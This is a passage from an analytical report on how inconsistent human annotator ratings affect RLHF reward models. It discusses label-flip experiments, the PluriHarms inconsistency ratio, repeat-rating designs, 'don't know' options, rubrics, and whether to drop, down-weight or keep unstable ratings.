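The order of the reward gaps can change if annotators flip their ratings more often on some pairs than on others. Suppose 90% of people prefer one of two answers about euthanasia but flip their ratings 30% of the time, while 80% prefer one of two pasta recipes and flip 5% of the time. The observed shares are 66% and 77%, so the stronger preference produces the smaller reward gap. If one kind of content did get less consistent ratings, a reward model would underestimate the strength of people's preferences about it.

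### Why more raters remove only some errors

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A. In one case, every annotator chooses the response they don't prefer 20% of the time, so A gets 56% of the votes. In another, A always appears on the right, and 20% of the people who prefer it choose the response on the left out of habit, so A gets 48%. The table shows how often a majority vote would favor A.

| Number of raters | Random flips | Habit of choosing the left |
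|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 48% |
| 5 | 61% | 46% |
| 101 | 89% | 34% |
| 1,001 | More than 99.9% | 10% |

Only 12% of the votes are wrong in the second case, compared with 20% in the first. But the wrong votes all favor B, so adding raters makes the wrong result more likely.

Averages of scores behave the same way. If single scores have a typical random error of 20 points and the interface raises every score by 5, the average of 100 scores has a typical random error of only 2 points but is still 5 points too high.

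Developers often collect just one vote per pair of responses, so a reward model has to combine evidence from many different pairs. Random flips in raters' choices tend to cancel out across pairs, but a habit that raters share, such as favoring longer answers, affects all the pairs, and the model learns it as part of what people prefer.

Pooling can also discard information. If five annotators split three to two and the developer records only the majority label, the record looks the same as if all five had agreed. A reward model trained on the five separate votes would fit a reward gap of 0.41 between the two responses. With only the majority label, the training penalty keeps falling as the gap grows, so the label sets no limit on the gap.

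Huang, Zong and colleagues argue in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that common training methods make models overfit to inconsistent labels because they treat contested pairs like unanimous ones. One of their examples is direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They propose a method that takes reliability into account. However, the disagreement they describe is between annotators, who may have firm but different preferences.

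### Training reward models on flipped labels

Wu tested how randomly reversing preference labels affects two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). The training data were 160,800 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset that records which response an annotator preferred. Wu reversed the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs and trained new models on each version. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

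The reward margin is the reward for the response the annotator preferred minus the reward for the other, averaged over the test pairs. Wu estimated that the margin halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger.

Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, changed much less. In the smaller model, it fell 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. With 50% flipped, when the labels no longer carried information, it fell 17.4 points to about chance.

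The earlier arithmetic explains most of this difference. Random flips shrink the gap between two responses but usually don't change which is ahead, and accuracy depends only on that order. If a model fitted the vote shares exactly, flipping 8% of labels would halve the gap for a 99% preference, flipping 19% would halve it for a 90% preference, and flipping 25% would at least halve every gap. The smaller model's 16.3% is within this range, but the larger model's 32.6% is above it, so the margin must also depend on how the model learns. Wu tested no level between 30% and 50%, so the 32.6% figure depends on the shape of a fitted curve.

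Smaller margins do little harm by themselves if they all shrink in proportion, since a developer could multiply the rewards to restore them. Changes in which response the model prefers are more serious, and they may not show up in accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's preference changed in 11% of test pairs, compared with training on the original labels. Accuracy barely moved because these changes corrected about as many errors as they introduced. Some of the changes might have happened without the flips, because training the same model twice from different random starting points can also change its preferences.

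Flipping labels also made the rewards depend more on length, a superficial feature of the responses. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped.

Wu imposed the flips, so these percentages show how much added error the two models could tolerate, not how many mistakes annotators make. Wu also notes that commercial reward models are usually much larger, with at least 7 billion parameters, and may tolerate more.

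The original dataset already contained errors. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels were wrong, based on a report that researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of pairs. But if both groups made random mistakes at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply that each was wrong about 25% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² is about 0.63). If they had different preferences, some of the disagreement would not be error.

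### Flips on close pairs

People change their answers most often when two options are close, so Wu also tested flips concentrated on close pairs. Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins in one version and the 30% with the largest in another.

Both models lost nearly all of their reward margin when Wu reversed the close pairs, but kept most of it when Wu reversed the clear ones. In the smaller model, preferences changed on 40% of test pairs after Wu reversed the close pairs and on 23% after Wu reversed the clear ones. Reversing a random 30% of pairs had changed preferences on 20% of test pairs.

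This probably overstates the effect of real inconsistency, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. Annotators who can't decide between two responses would choose each about half the time. If that happened on 30% of pairs, about 15% of all labels would flip, and the flips would not consistently favor the wrong response.

The result is also hard to explain with the Bradley-Terry formula. Each label pushes the reward model to widen the score gap in favor of the chosen response, and the size of the push is 1 minus the probability the model already assigns to that response being preferred.

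| Probability the model gives to the better response | Push from a correct label | Push from a reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (clear pair) | 0.05 toward the better response | 0.95 toward the worse response |
| 55% (close pair) | 0.45 toward the better response | 0.55 toward the worse response |

Wu argues that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns. That is true of correct labels, whose push is 0.45 for close pairs and 0.05 for clear ones. But reversing a label changes the push by 1 in both cases, so the formula gives no reason to expect more damage from reversing close pairs. Reversing clear pairs might do more damage, because they give the model its best evidence about what people prefer. The finding needs replication, preferably with close pairs whose labels flip at random.

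### Choosing among 64 responses

Developers use reward models to select better responses or to train models to write them, so Wu also tested whether flipped labels led to worse selections. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest, and Wu used a model trained on the original labels to judge the picks.

The improvement over a random pick shrank as Wu flipped more labels. The selected response scored 0.335 higher on average with the original labels, but almost no higher with half of them flipped.

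Yet the scores of every reward model's picks rose as the number of candidates grew, including those of the model trained on random labels. This is unavoidable, because the highest of 64 scores is usually well above their average even if the scores are meaningless. If they follow a bell curve, the highest is about 2.3 standard deviations above average. A developer who looked only at these scores would see an apparent improvement with every model.

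Wu says this happens at levels of corruption that accuracy can't reveal. That may be true of the intermediate levels, but not of the most extreme one, where accuracy had fallen to chance. The judge was also a reward model, not a person. It may share faults with the models it judged, such as a preference for length, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse people would have found the responses.

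### Predicting the choices of inconsistent people

Wu's experiment used artificial inconsistency, but Keswani and colleagues studied real inconsistency by training models to predict people's choices between kidney patients. Some models learned from one participant's choices and predicted that person's other choices. Another, a version of the language model GPT-2, learned from half of all participants' combined choices.

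The researchers compared the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both less stable with the 147 for whom both were more stable. The individual Bradley-Terry models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. The pooled model's error rate was only 5 points higher for that group, but it was less accurate than the individual models for every group. The individual Bradley-Terry models' error rate was 11 points lower for participants who were less stable on only one measure than for those who were less stable on both.

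Some of this extra error would remain even if the models had learned people's preferences perfectly. If a participant chooses one of two patients 80% of the time, a model that always predicts that choice will be wrong 20% of the time. The error rate therefore doesn't measure how much inconsistent choices distorted what the model learned. The researchers could measure this distortion by checking whether the model predicts the answer each participant gives most often on the repeated pairs.

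The groups are also likely to differ in error because the grouping depends partly on how stable the fitted models were. People whose choices are hard to model will tend to end up in the less stable group, and their choices will also be hard to predict.

The researchers also trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. In three of four comparisons, errors for the least stable group increased with the number of choices made since training. This fits with people gradually changing their rules, because random choices alone would make predictions equally poor throughout. For models trained on the first session, errors also rose in the most stable group, but about half as fast.

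### A measure of inconsistency without repeated ratings

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues devised an indirect measure of how inconsistently its annotators rated harm. They had three language models sort the prompts into 36 harm themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

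inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance in random groups of the person's ratings

Each random group contains as many prompts as the theme. If someone's ratings of privacy prompts have a variance of 400 and random groups of their ratings have an average variance of 800, the ratio is 0.5. Ghafouri and colleagues take a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. On average, annotators' ratios were below 1.

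The ratio does not measure inconsistency, because Li and colleagues deliberately made the prompts in each theme vary in harm, so they deserve different ratings. They had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful. One set ranged from a question about how to buy a gun legally to a request for a guide to smuggling guns. The final dataset of 150 prompts includes at most two versions of any request but covers the whole range of harm.

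Suppose one annotator rates five privacy prompts 5, 30, 50, 70 and 95 to match how harmful each one is. Another rates all five close to 60 because they all concern privacy. If their ratings of the other prompts vary equally, the first annotator gets a much higher inconsistency ratio. Yet the first may have judged the prompts more carefully, and either might give the same ratings a week later.

A statistical model in the paper's appendix also suggests that the ratio depends more on the prompts than on the annotator. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation in the ratio that annotators' characteristics didn't explain, while consistent differences between annotators accounted for only about 11%. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted the ratio, and concluded that developers can't screen out inconsistent annotators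 by their traits. But that conclusion, too, depends on whether the ratio measures inconsistency.

### Whether inconsistent annotators are more permissive

Ghafouri and colleagues divided annotators at the median ratio and found that the half with lower ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. Across all annotators, the ratio correlated at −0.65 with the average harm rating. The researchers conclude that averaging does not cancel out inconsistency, because inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive.

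If the two halves are equal in size, removing the half with higher ratios would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. This substantial change would correct a bias only if the remaining annotators were closer to the truth, and harm ratings have no agreed true value.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 could also produce a negative correlation between people who are perfectly consistent. In the following hypothetical example, two annotators agree on how ten prompts compare, but the strict one adds 30 points to each rating and the lenient one subtracts 30, within those limits.

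| Annotator | Five serious prompts in one theme | Five mild prompts outside it | Average rating | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 74 | 0.03 |
| Lenient | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 26 | 0.33 |

The lenient annotator's ratio is more than ten times the strict one's, even though neither has made an inconsistent judgment. The strict annotator's ratings of the serious prompts are almost the same because they are crowded at the top of the scale. Dividing by each annotator's own variance doesn't correct for this, since that variance is the same for both annotators in the example.

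If the mild prompts also formed a theme, the pattern would reverse for that theme and the two annotators' average ratios would be equal. So the limit produces a negative correlation only if strict annotators reach 100 within themes more often than lenient ones reach 0. This is plausible because the themes describe kinds of harm, but the published figures don't show how often it happened.

People may also use different rules. Someone who considers every prompt about self-harm dangerous would give high, similar ratings, while someone who distinguishes questions about prevention from requests for instructions would give lower, more varied ones. The second person would look more permissive and less consistent.

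Researchers could test the effect of the scale by simulating annotators who never change their minds but differ in strictness as much as the real ones do. If the simulated ratings produced a correlation near −0.65, inconsistency would not be needed to explain it. Having the real annotators rate the same prompts again would show more directly whether permissive annotators change their ratings more often.

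### How many majority labels changed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out annotators with high ratios changed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. According to the appendix, they compared annotators above and below the median, so the filter removed about half of them, although in their conclusion they describe the removed group as "only the most inconsistent annotators."

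The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt, counted ratings above or below 50 as votes, and took the majority as the label. They did this for all annotators, for those with low ratios and for those with high ratios. According to the appendix, 17 labels from the low-ratio group and 11 from the high-ratio group differed from the labels from all annotators.

PluriHarms has 150 prompts, according to Li and colleagues, which gives these percentages:

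| Labels counted | Calculation | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changed using only low-ratio annotators | 17 / 150 | 11.3% |
| Changed using only high-ratio annotators | 11 / 150 | 7.3% |
| Both counts added together | 28 / 150 | 18.7% |

The reported 18.6% matches the sum if the researchers truncated it instead of rounding. But the sum doesn't measure the effect of filtering out high-ratio annotators, because 11 of the changes occurred when the researchers kept only those annotators. The filter they describe produced changes on 11.3% of prompts, or about one in nine. Seventeen changes would also come to 18.7% if the simulation had covered only 91 prompts, but the appendix mentions no such restriction.

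Even the 11.3% figure may be weak evidence of inconsistency, because splitting annotators into a stricter and a more lenient half would change some labels no matter why the halves differ. If 52% of all annotators call a prompt harmful, the share might be 60% in the stricter half and 44% in the more lenient half, so using only the lenient half would reverse the label.

PluriHarms also contains many prompts near the dividing line. Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they aimed for 64% of the prompts to fall in the middle three of their 11 harm levels. A dataset with more clear-cut cases would probably have fewer labels that change.

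Small panels add to the instability. If 55% of annotators consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict about 41% of the time, even if every annotator is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues repeated the draws, which should reduce this effect. A better comparison would remove a random half of the annotators many times and count how many labels change. Only changes beyond that number could be due to differences between the high-ratio and low-ratio groups.

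## Collecting more reliable feedback and deciding what to do with unstable ratings

A developer who wants to know whether annotators would repeat their ratings has to ask some of them twice. Estimating reliability for a whole dataset takes few repeat ratings, but finding out which individual annotators are unreliable takes far more. No check can determine what to do with a rating that changes.

### Adding repeats to ordinary collection

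Suppose a developer pays 100 annotators $0.50 per rating to compare 100 pairs of AI responses each, for a total of 10,000 ratings and $5,000. A week later, the annotators rate another batch, which includes five pairs from the first session that are not marked as repeats. The 500 repeat ratings add $250, or 5% of the original cost.

The repeats should come on a separate day because people who answer again within minutes may remember their first answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used this design on a small scale. It collected 1,047 judgments, including 75 hidden repeats after three days, and kept the repeats out of the training data.

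Getting people to return is harder than paying for the ratings. In Keswani and colleagues' larger kidney study, 1,227 participants passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. People who return may also be more careful than those who don't, so a developer could offer a bonus for returning and compare the two groups' first-session ratings.

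Ghafouri and colleagues accept that checking every rating would be too expensive, so they suggest repeating a small subset. They consider it an open question how much checking is enough to improve the data.

### Checks that separate one cause from another

Identical repeats show how often ratings change. With a few additions, a developer can also learn something about the causes.

The simplest way to test whether position affects annotators' choices is to swap the two responses in half of the repeats. If annotators make the same choice 80% of the time when the positions stay the same and 65% when they change, position is affecting their choices. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, every repeat reversed the order, so there are no same-order repeats for comparison. Annotators gave the same score in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for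 meaning. They also gave the maximum similarity score to 46 of 48 pairs of identical responses and at least 4 to the other two, so they were probably paying attention when they changed the other scores.

Framing pairs need a similar baseline. If annotators give matching ratings to 80% of identical prompts and 70% of reworded ones, the wording accounts for about 10 percentage points of the 30% mismatch on reworded prompts. Several people should first check that the two versions ask the same thing.

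A developer can learn about an annotator's views on a value such as privacy by including several items that involve it and averaging the ratings, which reduces random error. If every annotator rates the same items, the developer can also test whether different groups interpret them differently.

Scoring each criterion separately can help when annotators switch between criteria. An annotator who finds a neutral answer about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next might give it steady scores for both balance and directness. People seem able to keep some criteria apart. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, human scores for simplicity and for preserving meaning had a correlation of only 0.25, while scores from language models had correlations above 0.8. But a rater's overall impression can still influence every score, which psychologists call a halo effect.

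The form should also record how strongly the annotator prefers one response, so the developer can check whether strong preferences recur more often than slight ones.

### How much a few repeats can reveal

The number of repeats needed depends on the question. These figures assume that the repeats are independent and that annotators match their earlier choices about 68% of the time, as in the memory study:

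| Aim | Repeats | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the overall match rate to within about 4 points | 500 | $250 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 68% and 77% for two kinds of content | 760 | $380 |
| Collect 20 repeats from each of 100 annotators | 2,000 | $1,000 |
| Repeat every rating once | 10,000 | $5,000 |

Twenty repeats are too few to estimate one annotator's consistency precisely. If an annotator gives the same rating again on 16 of them, the observed rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The annotator's true rate could be close to the 50% expected from coin tossing or higher than that of almost anyone in the retests.

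A developer who keeps only annotators with at least 16 matches would make many mistakes. An annotator with a true match rate of 80% would fail 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 68% would pass 18% of the time. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side of 80% would take about 250 repeats from each annotator, more than twice the number of original ratings. For most projects, then, repeats are useful for comparing tasks, instructions and kinds of content, but are a poor basis for judging individual annotators.

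### "Don't know" and "about the same"

An annotator with no preference needs some way to report it, and many survey researchers have recommended a "don't know" option for this reason. However, Krosnick and colleagues (2002) concluded in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* that the option lets people avoid the work of reporting opinions they do have, and that it reduces the number of answers without improving their quality. In their nine experiments within three household surveys, the people most attracted to a no-opinion option included those with the least education and those answering secretly.

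Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the advice again in an online survey of 4,810 Americans. Everyone could skip questions, but a random half also saw "don't know" among the answers to eight policy questions. That half gave no opinion 15% of the time. The other half skipped only 10 of the 19,240 questions put to them, so letting people skip questions is no substitute for offering "don't know" as an answer.

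The effect was largest for the estate tax, where 38.5% chose "don't know". One participant who had chosen it, and was later asked the same question without that option, wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid". People who knew little about politics were almost evenly split on the tax when they had to take a side. With the option available, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax, as one would expect if the option removed random answers. Support among the same group also moved away from an even split on infrastructure and abortion, by 6 and 7 points, but not on three other issues. Across all respondents and issues, the average shift was only 1 point and not statistically significant.

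Some of the people who chose "don't know" probably had a leaning. When asked how sure they were of their answers on the estate tax, people averaged 3.0 on a four-point scale without the "don't know" option and 3.39 with it. If the option removed some people without changing anyone else's confidence, the people it removed would have averaged about 2.4, between "not very sure" and "fairly sure". Krosnick and colleagues may therefore be right about some of these people and Elkjær and Wlezien about others.

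A "don't know" option may reduce effort more in AI feedback, because an annotator paid per rating earns the same for a quick "don't know" as for a careful choice. A developer can reduce this temptation by asking annotators who answer "don't know" which response they would choose if they had to. The developer would then have a record of both the annotator's leaning and their uncertainty.

The rating form should offer both "about the same" and "don't know", because someone who finds two greetings equally good has judged them, while someone who can't tell which of two tax explanations is correct has not. People differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one annotator called a tie and the other preferred one of the answers. When two annotators both picked a side,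 they agreed well, with kappas from 0.59 to 0.83. Researchers who retest raters should also count a switch from A to a tie separately from a switch from A to B, because switching to B is a much clearer sign of inconsistency.

### Rubrics, instructions and time to think

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response. It should make ratings steadier if they vary because the question is vague, but recent tests of rubrics have mostly measured accuracy or agreement between people.

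In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators chose between responses in 100 cases. Their choices matched the benchmark's labels 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% of the time with rubrics written by a language model. Their choices must therefore have differed between the two conditions in at least 31% of cases, so a rubric can change what people choose, for better or worse. *DETECT* reports good agreement between reviewers (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75) after a language model refined the rubric. Agreement was lower in an earlier study with the original criteria, but the researchers caution that the datasets differed in size and the figures are not directly comparable.

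Sometimes people judge better without a rubric. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing attorneys evaluate AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, using prompts meant to produce three levels of quality. When attorneys compared two documents, they favored the one intended to be better 67% of the time. Scoring with detailed rubrics put the documents in the intended order only 54% of the time and took more than twice as long. The advantage of direct comparison grew when the researchers pooled the judgments on each task. The average rank correlation was then 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. The rubrics may have missed qualities that lawyers recognize but find hard to list. The result depends on whether the prompts produced the intended differences in quality.

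A rubric can make raters more consistent while making the measure worse. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about researchers who defined television violence so precisely that their coders agreed closely. But the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, short tasks and small pilots to find mistakes in the instructions, but warn against defining every vague concept exhaustively.

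Instructions can also affect ratings by changing what people believe about the AI. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who believes the car will drive perfectly should prefer the short road, but someone who expects mistakes should not. In an experiment, telling people about a system's capabilities changed which behavior they preferred. If annotators form different impressions of a system on different days, their ratings may change even though their values haven't. Giving them standard background information might prevent this, though the experiment did not test whether it makes people more consistent.

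The evidence on deliberation is mixed. In Jenke and King's surveys, extra time was associated with more consistent answers only up to about ten seconds. In the larger kidney study, people who took longer gave slightly less stable answers, even after Keswani and colleagues accounted for how difficult each choice was. They may have taken longer because they were torn, so this doesn't show that thinking made them inconsistent. To find out whether deliberation helps, a developer could randomly assign some annotators to write down a reason for each side before choosing, then ask everyone to judge the same pairs again a week later.

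### The case for dropping ratings

Annotators who don't read the responses give uninformative ratings, and a few such annotators can noticeably change the results. In *ProactBench* (2026), eight people compared ordinary AI responses with responses written using a rubric, and they preferred the rubric-based responses in 79.9% of comparisons. One rater spent a median of 20 seconds per comparison, though the researchers thought careful reading would take at least 60. Excluding this rater's 20 judgments raised the figure to 89.5%.

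Speed was a reasonable ground for excluding the rater, and the researchers set the 60-second rule before seeing the data, so they could not have chosen it to favor their result. But the excluded rater preferred the rubric-based response only 20% of the time. Choosing at random would produce a rate that low in fewer than 1% of sets of 20, so the ratings were probably not random. The rater may have had a habit, such as choosing the shorter response, or may have really preferred the responses they chose.

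Disagreement with other annotators is a weaker reason to exclude someone. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* began with six annotators and excluded one whose agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the rest. The excluded annotator could have been careless or had different tastes. Asking them to rate a few pairs twice might have helped to tell which.

Dropping individual ratings that change makes preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose an annotator prefers response A to response B with a probability of 75%. Asked twice, this person chooses A both times in 56% of cases, B both times in 6%, and one of each in 38%. If the developer drops the conflicting answers, 90% of the remaining ones favor A. The reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula doubles from 1.10 to 2.20, and it would double whatever the original preference.

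Whether the filter improves the data depends on why the annotator's answers vary. If the annotator firmly prefers A but sometimes misclicks, the filtered figure of 90% is closer to the truth. If the annotator is torn, the original 75% was already right, and the filter makes a weak preference look strong. The filter also keeps half of the answers from people who choose at random, since their repeated answers match half the time by chance.

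Excluding people who change their answers can distort an estimate of public opinion even more. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people always choose A, 10 always choose B, and 60 are torn and choose A 40% of the time. The whole group chooses A 54% of the time. If the developer removes the 60, support for A rises to 75%, which reflects only the minority who found the question easy.

### Down-weighting and keeping

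Instead of removing unreliable annotators, a developer can give them less weight. If everyone is trying to identify the same correct answer and errors are independent, the best weight for an annotator who is wrong with probability f is

weight = ln((1 − f) / f)

An annotator who is wrong 10% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is wrong 30% of the time gets 0.85, and one who guesses at random gets 0.

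The error rate, f, is hard to estimate. For the annotator who matched 16 of 20 repeats, the interval from 58% to 92% corresponds to error rates between about 30% and 4%, and to weights between 0.85 and 3.1. The developer could get a steadier estimate by pulling each person's match rate toward the group average. But the formula assumes that there is a correct answer and that changing one's answer is a mistake, so it is unsuitable for questions of taste or values. It would also give full weight to someone who always picks the left-hand response, unless the repeats swap positions.

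The argument for keeping unstable ratings is that they can still show which response an annotator tends to prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on the preference of an annotator who picks one response 75% of the time can be defensible. When an annotator rates the same pair twice, a developer can keep both answers at half the usual weight, without deciding which one was real. Two votes for A then push the reward model toward A, while one vote each way pushes it toward treating the responses as equal. Keeping all ratings is also easier to defend when only the pooled result matters, as in *LLMAdBench*, where random halves of the judgments produced almost the same overall preferences.

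Keeping unstable ratings does not help with errors that annotators share, such as a habit of choosing longer answers. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend treating their four kinds of rating differently. They would exclude or down-weight non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, repair the task or screen annotators to deal with artifacts, and train on genuine preferences. This would be sensible if developers could reliably tell the four kinds apart, but two ratings of one response are seldom enough to do so.

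No study appears to show that filtering out people's unstable ratings improves a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question, although they found that removing annotators they considered inconsistent changed average harm ratings in PluriHarms. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained a model on only strong preferences, and it predicted 72.8% of those choices correctly. The paper did not compare this model with one trained on all the preferences, and strong preferences are probably easier to predict.

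To test fairly whether filtering out unstable ratings helps, a developer would train one reward model on all the ratings, another on only the stable ones, and a third on a random subset the same size as the stable set. The developer would then test all three on the same new comparisons, including close calls. If the test contained only stable choices, the filtered model could look better just because the test left out the hard cases.

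### What the annotators are there to do

The choice between these methods also depends on why a developer asked people for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers don't have time to review. They may provide evidence about a fact or about a community's views. Or they may have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the AI should behave.

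Coyne illustrates the difference with earlier work at two companies. The OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. Rejecting people who disagree makes sense if annotators are supposed to apply the researchers' preferences, but not if they are supposed to represent the public.

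Coyne discusses agreement with designers and between annotators. The last column below applies the same reasoning to people who disagree with themselves:

| Role | A question that suits it | What to do with an unstable rating |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' standard | Which response best fits company policy? | Clarify the policy, then correct or discard the rating |
| Give evidence about a fact | Is this true, given what you know? | Give it less weight and consult an expert |
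| Give evidence about a community's views | Do you find this offensive? | Keep both answers and report how opinion is spread |
| Exercise authority for the public | Should the AI be able to produce this? | Let the person reconsider or abstain, and count the result |

In the third row, the annotator belongs to a representative sample, so unstable ratings are part of what the developer wants to measure. If the developer had instead chosen a few people for their skill at guessing what others find offensive, an unstable rating would be poor evidence and should count for less.

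In the fourth row, dropping people because they waver resembles taking away their vote, since elections don't exclude undecided voters. Coyne argues, though, that being an annotator doesn't by itself give someone authority. For that, the group has to be random or representative, and the company has to agree to be bound by it. Few feedback projects seem likely to meet these conditions, and a developer doesn't consult the public just by keeping every rating from an arbitrary group of paid workers. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, find that current practice falls short of survey standards in several ways, including how developers define the population annotators are supposed to represent.

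Unclear roles may make ratings unstable. Coyne notes that the InstructGPT instructions told annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard, and suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators disagree. The same annotator could also apply the company's standard one day and their own another day.

Coyne recommends collecting feedback on different qualities separately. The designers can decide style, since the company is responsible for how its product talks. Judging offensiveness requires evidence about community standards, and judging the accuracy of a medication dose requires factual evidence. Coyne favors letting the public decide political controversies, such as whether an AI should answer or refuse a question about who won the 2020 US election. That example is debatable, because a representative group might legitimately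 decide whether the AI should discuss the election, but not who won it.

Rating each quality separately costs more than collecting a single overall rating, and the developer must decide how much each quality counts. With a single rating, each annotator makes that decision implicitly and may weigh the qualities differently each time.

### When someone has changed their mind

When an annotator changes a rating, the new one is sometimes better. An annotator might approve of an AI's advice about an aging parent, then notice after a week's thought that it ignored what the parent wanted. Averaging the two ratings, or treating the second as noise, would discard what the annotator learned.

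Keswani and colleagues argue that AI should follow legitimate changes of this kind and ignore changes due to fatigue or wandering attention. The two are hard to tell apart in their own data. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Their later choices are the better guide if they had clarified their views, but their earlier choices are better if they had grown tired. Giving more weight to recent choices suits people who are learning what they think, while training methods that tolerate noise suit people whose choices vary at random.

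A third rating can help show whether annotators who changed their answers changed their minds or just varied by chance. If an annotator has a fixed tendency and varies only by chance, the third answer after a change will match the second exactly half the time, however strong the tendency. People who have really changed their minds should mostly keep the new answer. If 40 annotators changed their answers, chance alone would lead at least 30 of them to give the new answer again a week later only about once in 1,000 tries. Remembering the second answer could produce the same pattern, so the third rating should also come after a delay.

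The developer can also show annotators their two answers and ask which one they now endorse and why. It is best to ask after all the repeats, because the question may change later answers. The reasons annotators give are useful but not conclusive, since some people in Wu's experiment readily explained why they had chosen a response they had in fact rejected. Most changes probably don't result from reflection, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded about moral dilemmas.

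If an annotator endorses the new answer for a reason related to the response, the developer should train on that answer and keep the old one on record with its date. If the annotator endorses neither answer, the developer should treat the pair as a close call.

### Greetings, factual answers and contested moral questions

For greetings, a developer can replace the 100-point score with a yes-or-no question about whether the reply is acceptable. Someone whose scores for a polite greeting vary would probably answer yes every time. If people keep changing even that answer, the developer should look for inattention or a confusing form. Designers can choose among acceptable greetings themselves as a matter of house style, so it makes little sense to train a reward model on small differences in the greetings' scores.

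Checking factual answers is more useful than collecting repeated opinions about them. If an annotator calls a statement about medication accurate on Monday and inaccurate on Thursday, averaging the two ratings doesn't show whether the statement is true. The annotator should have a "can't judge" option, and a pharmacist or a reliable reference should settle the point. Ordinary readers are still well placed to judge whether the explanation is clear.

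On contested moral questions, the developer should generally keep the ratings of people who waver, unless there is independent evidence that they weren't reading. Suppose annotators compare two answers about assisted dying, one stressing personal choice and the other stressing the protection of vulnerable people. The form should let them record how strongly they lean and say if they are torn, which is different from saying the answers are equally good. Repeating the comparison on another day would show how firmly people hold their views, and asking several questions about the same value would show whether a leaning extends beyond one pair. The developer can then report how many people firmly favor each answer, how many lean toward it, and how many are undecided. A reward model that has to reduce all of this to one number should at least learn a small gap between the two answers when most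 people are close to the middle.
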